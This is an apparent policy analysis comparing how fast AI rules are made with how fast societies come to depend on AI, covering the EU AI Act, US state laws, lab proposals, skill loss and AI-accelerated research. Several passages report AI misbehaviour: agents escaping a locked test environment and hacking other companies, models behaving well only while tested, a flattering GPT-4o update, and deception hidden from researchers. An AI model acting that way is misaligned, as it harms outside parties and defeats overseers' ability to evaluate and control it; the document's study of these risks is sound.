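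The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment postponing them (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, the EU postponed the duties so that the necessary standards and support would be in place first. Companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to follow the rules five years after the Act was proposed.

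American states have moved faster. California legislators introduced the state's transparency law, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York's RAISE Act dates from March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect that same month, but the independent audits it requires start only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

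International rules take the longest to make. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, which may not be binding.

The table subtracts each of these periods from two of the test speeds. The remainder is the time people would have to gather evidence before making a proposal.

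| Rule | Proposal to application | Time left if the lag is ten years | Time left if the lag is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 year | 9 years | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 year 10 months | 8 years 2 months | 2 months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | 3 years 10 months | 6 years 2 months | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 6 years 8 months to 7 years 4 months | 2 years 8 months to 3 years 4 months | None |
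| UN rules on autonomous weapons | At least 15 years | None | None |

If people become dependent within three months, all these rules come too late, even if the evidence is complete on the day of release.

The figures for the states look better than they should, partly because they leave out failed bills such as SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The quickest laws also require the least, since those in California and New York mainly make developers publish information and report incidents. That is easier to arrange than testing hospital software against standards that do not exist.

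### Anthropic's move from transparency to binding rules

Anthropic asked for light rules first and strict ones later. Amodei explained why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which cites Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might behave dangerously itself, but it was unclear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower, binding rules.

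By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks clear, mostly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. Policymakers were becoming more willing to act, but Amodei worried that their early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. The essay proposes regulating the most powerful models rather like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

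This sequence makes sense if adoption takes ten years, but works poorly if it takes two. If Congress took as long as New York, a federal law proposed in June 2026 would apply from April 2028. Anthropic's proposal would give developers six months after enactment to engage an independent evaluator, which could push the first required evaluation to late 2028. By then, people would depend on models released in the first half of 2026. Rules to stop Mythos-level hacking ability from spreading are already too late, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about eleven weeks after the essay came out.

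The transparency laws also probably did not supply the decisive evidence. California's law had taken effect only three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had discovered the model's abilities in its own tests.

Governments could have used the early years better by building the parts of a binding system that take longest. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". In 2023, governments could have begun training evaluators and giving an agency access to developers' records without knowing which danger would appear first. Amodei answers that most policymakers then saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and that transparency "felt like all that was possible". He may well be right, but that means political resistance delayed binding rules as much as uncertainty about the risks did.

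Amodei reasons the same way about the next stage. He writes that future AI may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need tougher rules, but he warns against acting too early. He does recommend preparing for a faster response. But if waiting for clear evidence left policy a year behind on cyberattacks, waiting again could leave it behind on something worse.

### Missing tests and the advantage to incumbents

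OpenAI published a rival blueprint eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's version provision by provision and finds that its most important requirements depend on agreed ways to measure loss of control and an AI's ability to improve itself, and on a body of certified assessors, none of which exist yet. Khan expects these to take years. Definitions can be slow too. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which ones companies must report.

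These problems also apply to Anthropic's proposal, since it covers loss of control and automated research. Khan has another criticism specific to OpenAI's blueprint, which would require a government centre to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so understaffing at the centre would not delay releases. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there will be a period when neither is in force. Anthropic would accept an override only through a federal law at least as strict as its own strongest proposals.

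The other main objection is that strict rules favour large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt most start-ups, which weakens this charge. They would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a growing company would still face the full cost of testing when it crossed these thresholds, while its larger rivals would already have the staff for it.

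Under the exemption, a small company could release an equally dangerous model without any of these duties. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed. Such a threshold requires tests that are still missing, so a legislature that acts now has to use computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

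### When rules move fast

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power, as when they grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash and paused Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though Khan notes that the order focused on voluntary checks before release. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models followed later that month.

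These cases are evidence that governments can use existing powers quickly, but weaker evidence of how quickly they can create new ones. Using a power designed for something else is also risky. The export controls, for example, led Anthropic to withdraw the models even from defenders.

The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, is a better example of fast legislation. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused an international outcry by generating thousands of such images, some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days. In March, the European Parliament added a ban to its version of a bill amending the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission,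 *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Eleven months from scandal to ban is fast by any standard in the table. But lawmakers had a head start, because the Commission had proposed the underlying bill in November 2025, before the outcry, to simplify the Act. The harm was also obvious, and hardly any legitimate business depended on these tools. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties by up to 16 months.

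The 11 months also cover only the response to the scandal. Sexual deepfakes had existed since the late 2010s, and Abraham and colleagues estimated that the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022. The ban took four years and nine months from that date.

A rule also doesn't work everywhere from the day it applies. Shortly before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

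### How dependence weakens later rules

In E + M < L, dependence sets a deadline, but growing dependence can also lengthen M. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a technology accumulates people with an interest in its survival, who obstruct attempts to control it. Banning the triage tool in its first year would upset one vendor, but five years later a ban would also upset hospitals that had cut their payrolls and a finance ministry that had spent the savings. These groups would lobby against the ban, and some of their arguments would be correct, since closing emergency departments could kill more patients than the faulty tool does.

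Regulators also have fewer remedies when a tool is hard to replace. If retraining triage nurses to work without the tool took two years, a regulator could hardly suspend it, and would probably have to settle for a fine and the vendor's promise to fix the problem. The vendor would know this, and would have less reason to fix it quickly.

Public services are in the hardest position because they can't turn people away while they change systems. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes how these services can come to rely on AI without anyone deciding that they should. An employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, while a government takes months or years to introduce a rule. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many were already using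 the tools to draft policy and letters. Salahuddin and colleagues add that responsibility is often split between IT, security, legal and purchasing departments, none of which has a mandate covering what ordinary employees do with AI. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often this happens.

The AI Act classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. But as adopted in 2024, it exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. Those intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act. Almost all of a ten-year lag could therefore pass before the duties applied to a public hospital that installed its triage tool early.

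Slow adoption gives legislators time to make rules stricter, but they may instead relax them before anyone depends on the technology. The Commission presented the 2026 amendment partly as a way to make European businesses more competitive, and one of the members who steered it through Parliament described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

### Rules designed to need less time

Governments could respond faster by agreeing in advance what will happen if a measurement crosses a threshold. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes this for robots. Liu divides the delay into three parts: the time until governments can see what is happening, the time until they act, and the time until help reaches the people affected. In one example, a warehouse operator reports how many hours its robots work. If those hours rise by more than 20% in a year while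 people's hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%, a review begins. Liu says the numbers are illustrative and untested.

A trigger of this kind can shorten the argument over whether to act. The argument over Vioxx lasted 51 months after regulators received the first worrying trial results, and a rule agreed beforehand might have shortened it considerably. But a trigger can't take effect until the figures are reported. If robot hours doubled every three months, they would rise by 20% in less than a month, and an annual report could reveal this eleven months late. Companies may also manipulate the figures, which is why Liu recommends outside verification. Liu's trigger also only starts a review, so someone must still find and apply a remedy.

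Triggers can also delay rules. The Commission wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that the supporting standards were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Parliament replaced this with fixed dates to give companies predictability, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement. That was probably safer, because a trigger that depends on the regulator's own progress gives the rule's opponents a reason to slow the preparations.

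Another option is for the legislature to set the aim and let an agency fill in and update the details. Anthropic proposes this when it asks for a review, at least once a year, of which developers its rules cover. Delegation is much quicker than passing a new law each time, but American agencies normally have to publish binding changes in draft, invite comments and give reasons. Marchant describes agency rule-making as frequently "ossified". Khan defends the procedure because the most technically skilled companies could easily influence an agency that was free to rewrite its rules at will. Delegation therefore suits a two-year lag better than a three-month one.

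Requiring approval before release does the most to keep adoption from getting ahead of regulation, because once the law is in force, nobody can come to depend on a new model until evaluators have finished with it. But Anthropic's detailed framework is weaker than its comparison with aircraft suggests. Its options for lawmakers include fines for releasing unsafe models and a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation. Both could leave the first dangerous model in use unless the agency also took the more extreme step of restricting access to it.

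Full approval would require a lot of evaluators. Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Even if an AI model needed only eight weeks, Google would have three or four models under review at any time, because it recently released one every two to two and a half weeks. If all five of the leading American developers that Khan counts kept up that pace, about 18 models would be under review. Exempting minor updates would reduce the number, but it could also have exempted the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering, which was supposed to be minor.

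Even a well-staffed evaluator would miss some dangers. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that some appear only after users have trained a model further or connected it to other tools. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. CFG concludes that governments should forbid some kinds of system before anyone builds them. That avoids the race with adoption, but it requires legislators to identify the dangerous kinds in advance, and Collingridge thought such predictions failed.

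Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. Croy objects that if a technology's harms can't be predicted, nobody can say how much to pay for the ability to reverse it. This is a serious problem for a whole industry, but less so for a hospital, which knows what two triage nurses per shift cost. A rule that emergency departments must be able to sort patients by hand would help with almost any fault in the tool, so legislators could write it before they knew what the fault was. The rule would lengthen the adoption lag rather than speed up the law, and it would be far easier to pass while the nurses were still employed.

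## Social adaptation and people's ability to oversee AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the expected harm from AI without changing what AI can do or how widely it spreads. For example, a hospital could require triage nurses to keep practicing their skills, so that a fault in its AI tool does less harm. Bernardi and colleagues think the alternative, changing the AI itself or restricting who gets it, will become less practical as training gets cheaper, because governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens.

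### How long one turn of the adaptation cycle takes

Adaptation can reduce harm at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly, defence makes the use less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. If criminals use AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence) and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

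One of the paper's worked examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Companies, governments and armed forces hand over important decisions because AI seems more efficient, until nobody can oversee those decisions. To avoid this, regulators could keep AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as new drugs have to pass trials. As a defence, they could require a person to approve some decisions, or have auditors check decisions before anyone acts on them. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role. The defences and the remedy work only if people can still recognise a bad decision and take the work back.

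Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle by which a society arrives at such measures. People identify and assess a risk, do the same for possible responses, then put some of those responses in place and measure how well they work, which starts the next cycle. They don't say how long a cycle takes, but they note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm. Researchers in Britain linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places in 2007. Adapting to AI could be harder, because AI systems often cause harm much less directly than smoking does.

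Some turns are faster. The European Union banned nudification tools 11 months after the Grok scandal. If a turn takes C months and the adoption lag is L months, a society gets about L/C turns before it depends on the technology. If each turn takes a year, the society gets ten turns at the slowest test speed, two at the middle speed and none at the fastest, where dependence takes three months. If turns are as slow as the one for smoking, it gets none at any of the three speeds.

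The cycle can also start before anyone is harmed. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Acting early only helps against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

### What OpenAI and its Foundation fund

OpenAI calls this kind of work resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, a statement for the company's non-profit foundation, Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment. The Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. Its resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. At the time of the statement, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. On 1 October 2026, its home page still linked to that statement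 as the latest news on the programme, so it is hard to say what the money will achieve.

Zaremba compares AI with fire, which societies took millennia to make safe, and electricity, which took decades, and writes that resilience to AI is developing in years. The history is not very encouraging for a plan with that schedule, because in both cases people learned from accidents over a long period. Building codes followed fires, and insulated wires and circuit breakers became standard after electrocutions. If AI spread fast, people would not have that long to learn. Zaremba proposes building the protections alongside the technology, but it is still unclear how much of this anyone can do without the accidents.

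OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models and products, along with training and technical support, for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offers tools, training and expertise to the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash.

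Much of this help therefore consists of more AI. That's reasonable for defenders who need to find software flaws before attackers do, but it also makes them more reliant on a few developers' models. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI systems may produce work that people can't supervise alone, so people would come to rely on AI auditors. An oversight body would already be in this position if it could review a government's AI only by using a developer's AI.

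A much smaller programme suggests how long even the early steps of the cycle take. In April 2026, OpenAI published policy proposals and promised to support other people's work on them. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses, which share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027, at least ten months after the proposals were published. Most will deliver studies, frameworks or prototypes, which somebody would still have to put into practice.

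Some of these projects could speed up later policy responses. One will link measurable signs of disruption in the job market to policies prepared in advance. Another will design "livelihood insurance" that would pay out in response to broad changes in a person's occupation. If a legislature had already passed such a scheme, workers wouldn't have to wait for a new law after losing their jobs.

### Defences that can be ready before the danger

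A vaccine protects against a particular pathogen, but a good mask or an indoor air cleaner works against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has seen yet. Zaremba prioritises such "pathogen-agnostic" defences because AI could help people make a wide range of biological threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes clean-air technology, better respiratory protection and systems that detect outbreaks earlier.

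Air-cleaning equipment in a school protects children equally well whether hospitals took ten years or three months to adopt AI, but installing it is slow. As OpenAI puts it, "biology is physical", and progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI therefore helps attackers faster than defenders, since AI tools for biology might improve at the pace of computing while physical defences don't.

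Slow adoption of AI by ordinary organisations does little to extend the deadline for installing air cleaners, which is the date when an attacker can make a dangerous pathogen. A government that delayed installing them because few firms had integrated AI would be basing its schedule on the wrong measure.

People also don't need to know what will go wrong to set up backup power for hospitals, rehearse restarting an electricity grid, or practice sorting patients by hand.

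Other measures depend on experience. Staff, for example, have to see a tool's mistakes before they can learn which of its answers to distrust. Zaremba's programme on young people starts with research because families and schools still lack good evidence about AI's effects on learning and development. Some of those effects may take years to appear. The AI literacy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also depends partly on experience, since a course written for last year's models may teach people to look for errors that newer models no longer make.

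### Do people keep the skills they need to check AI?

Requiring a nurse to approve every rating protects patients only if the nurse can tell when a rating is wrong. The best-known evidence that people may lose such skills is a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study. Sánchez reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning and found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI detection aid. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. Adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided examinations. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

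Such adjustments can't rule out every other cause in a before-and-after comparison, and three months is too short to show whether the drop would have grown or disappeared.

The Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Its results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting effect as large as the Polish one. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high after AI arrived. In Norway, the odds of finding a sizeable polyp after the aid was gone were 0.93 times the original level, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The two studies measured different outcomes, since the Norwegian doctors estimated polyp size by eye and did not wait for laboratory results. Results also varied a lot between doctors, with detection falling for six of the 13, rising for five and staying about the same for two.

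Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might become less attentive while they have access to AI and recover after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, which would fit this explanation.

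If so, the Polish result is more relevant to an emergency. When an AI system fails without warning, staff have to work without it that same day. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final-phase examinations, on average, about four months after those with the aid, so they had time to readjust.

AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with an AI aid later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could account for the difference.

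None of these studies tested what happens when people stop doing a job. The doctors all kept performing colonoscopies, with or without AI assistance. A nurse whose hospital lets software do all the sorting gets no practice, so her skills would probably decline more than theirs did, although this evidence is not enough to estimate how much more.

The research is also slow compared with adoption. The Norwegian trial began in November 2021, and its results were published four years and seven months later. It examined one skill with one product in one country. At the two-year adoption speed this report tests, hospitals would have come to depend on the product long before they could read the results.

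### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about a larger loss than that of any one profession's skills. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people's work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. Because companies need workers, workers have money to spend, and other companies make what those workers want.

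If AI does more of the work, this second reason weakens, and the first can weaken as a result. Workers who are easy to replace can't achieve much by striking. Consumers without wages have less influence over what companies make. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous or well represented. Those with economic power can then buy political influence, which makes further changes of this kind easier. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence their own future, perhaps permanently, even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

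Nurses could lose their power to make a hospital fix problems without anyone deciding to take it away, through steps that each seem sensible. Suppose that an AI triage tool makes fewer mistakes than the average nurse. The hospital lets it sort the simple cases, then nearly all of them, and doesn't replace nurses who retire. The nursing school drops its triage course because nobody is hiring for triage. Ten years earlier, nurses who thought the waiting room was dangerous could have refused to work until the managers fixed it, but now the managers can ignore them.

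The nursing school may drop the course even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over. A student who expects triage jobs to disappear within five years has good reason to study something else now. Skills could therefore become scarce before the AI meant to replace them works, and the shortage would give people a reason to install it anyway.

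Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that arguments like this leave out most of how societies respond to threats. These arguments include feedback that makes things worse, but none that slows the process down. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it. Even an expectation can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could produce major social conflict before the AI arrives, so a smooth decline is unlikely.

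This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker reason for reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that people might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Social reactions can also favour AI. Jedlička lists attachment among the relevant mechanisms, and subscribers who organised to keep GPT-4o forced OpenAI to bring it back.

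Another reason for doubt is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners often do well in democracies because they vote, which suggests deliberate control can survive without economic usefulness, at least for part of the population. But pensioners live alongside workers whom the state does need and who expect to be pensioners one day, and there is no example yet of a democracy in which hardly anyone's work matters.

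Slow integration doesn't remove this danger, because the argument depends on the order of the steps, not their speed. A hospital that loses one triage nurse a year eventually has none, just like a hospital that dismisses them all at once. Slow change may even be harder to notice, since people tend to compare this year with last year. But it gives them more chances to object. In ten years, most democracies hold at least two national elections, and a hospital negotiates about ten annual budgets. With a lag of three months, the change may be complete before the next election or budget. People would notice it more easily, but only after losing much of their bargaining power.

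### Who could still sort patients by hand?

Suppose that a tenth of a region's triage nurses leave the profession each year, and that new nurses learn triage only with the tool. Of the original nurses, 97% would remain after three months, 81% after two years, and 35% after ten years. The last figure probably exaggerates the loss of skill, since schools would keep teaching triage without the tool for some time if hospitals adopted it slowly.

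If adoption takes ten years, the hospital can easily return to sorting patients by hand in the early years, and experienced nurses would notice when the tool's ratings seemed wrong. By year ten, many of their colleagues have learned from the tool what an urgent patient looks like. If it has always rated elderly patients with unusual heart attack symptoms as less urgent, newer nurses may believe that those patients can safely wait. To discover the error, somebody would have to compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients. The hospital has time to prevent this. For example, nurses could rate some patients each month before seeing the tool's rating, which would keep them in practice and show how well they can still sort patients without it.

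If the hospital comes to depend on the tool within two years, most of the nurses who can do the job without it will still be working in the region, though some will be out of practice. They could spot the tool's errors if the hospital kept a few of them and gave them time to check its output. The hospital could test their unaided skills perhaps twice before it became dependent, so it would have very little evidence about how quickly those skills fade when deciding how many nurses to keep.

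If adoption takes three months, the nurses have left the hospital, though their skills are almost intact. The doctors who see patients after triage are the most likely to notice the fault, but in the example nobody recognises the pattern until month four. The hospital would then have to persuade its former nurses to come back, which gets harder as they find other jobs. This would be much easier if, before switching the tool on, the hospital had arranged to pay some of them to stay on call.

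## Use inside AI companies, where the lag is close to zero

An AI company can use a new model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model before releasing it to the public. Adoption lag is measured from public release, so for internal use it can even be negative, because the company's researchers may come to depend on a model that nobody outside has tried. A hospital can arrange for nurses to stay on call when it adopts an AI triage tool, because it chooses when to switch the tool on, but it has no say over when the developer starts using the underlying model.

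If the main danger is AI that helps build more capable AI, slow adoption outside AI companies may not help much. Suppose hospitals take ten years to come to depend on a model, while its developer uses each model to build the next within four months. In that time the developer would build thirty more models. Most of what hospitals learn about a model would reach the developer after that model had helped build its successor.

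A model can also harm outsiders before release. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI also shows early signs of dependence on coding agents. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that attendance fell this year as the agents got better at troubleshooting, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions, although the experts still work at the company.

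### What the companies' figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed recent figures. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

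These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and that choice changed between March and October. The change could have a large effect on these shares, because success varies so much by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers learned to delegate three checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

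The figures also don't measure research progress, because an agent can complete its task even if the experiment is pointless. Researchers told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour may be changing.

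Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work that Claude did entirely by itself. To measure this, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and messages. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. The resulting index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so it is weak evidence of whether Claude leads the tasks that matter most.

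Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is the most striking figure but probably the least informative, because the real productivity gain is unclear, as The Decoder notes. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI made that half eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

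### Is AI development speeding up?

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is that scores on an index of AI benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration,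 but that figure does not come from a controlled experiment.

If the central estimate is right, every safety plan with a fixed response time has become worse. In the twelve months the vendor takes to find and fix the triage tool's fault, models advance as far as they used to in about 23 months.

METR did not measure how well models do messy work without clear answers, and it does not claim that AI is improving itself without people. Readers also can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that analysis was also redacted.

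Outsiders who watched only public releases could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models are consistent with steady progress and one jump at Mythos. Only the scores of unreleased models make the acceleration clear. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own staff had not expected it.

### Anthropic's threshold

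Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its public risk report for August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The company was more hesitant in a private version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version gave a central estimate of slightly under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

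METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

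The policy allows this, since the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. But the statement is a judgment about the future, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research today, nor is it evidence that the models are dangerous. It is useful mainly because it can trigger precautions before the acceleration is certain. A threshold that required fully automated research would be reached much later, and an earlier review by METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before that point.

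### The plan to have AI solve alignment

AI companies also hope to use this speed for safety. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says in its September report that the same system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It could look for faults in models, improve monitoring and help secure critical infrastructure. OpenAI is pursuing automated research partly for these uses.

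This plan needs a period in which models are good enough to help with safety research but not yet too dangerous to use for it. AI also has to help safety researchers about as much as it helps the people who make models more capable.

Suppose that this period would last D years at the old pace of progress. If AI now makes capabilities advance g times as fast, the period lasts only D/g years. If AI also makes safety research s times as fast, people can do

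D × s/g

years' worth of safety research before the period ends, measured at the old pace. With D = 2 and both kinds of research going twice as fast, they get the full two years' worth in one calendar year. If safety research goes only 1.5 times as fast, they get a year and a half's worth. Work that AI can't speed up, such as passing a law, gets half the time it would have had. So AI-assisted safety research could survive a much shorter period, provided that s keeps up with g.

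It may not, because METR's estimate of g covers tasks with clear answers, and many questions in alignment don't have them. A researcher can see whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has become better at hiding it. Even in mathematics, where errors are relatively easy to prove, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. A similar error in an alignment argument might go unnoticed until somebody relied on it.

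However, a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering, such as building tests, running them on many versions of a model and reading the results. Agents that succeed at most checks on training runs can probably already help with this. People would still make most of the decisions about what to test, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

There is little evidence on whether safety teams are keeping up. Anthropic published how it divided its computing power over one week in July, but warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share does not measure the effort spent on it. METR had planned to check the division between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. OpenAI (2026) says that it "cannot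 assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

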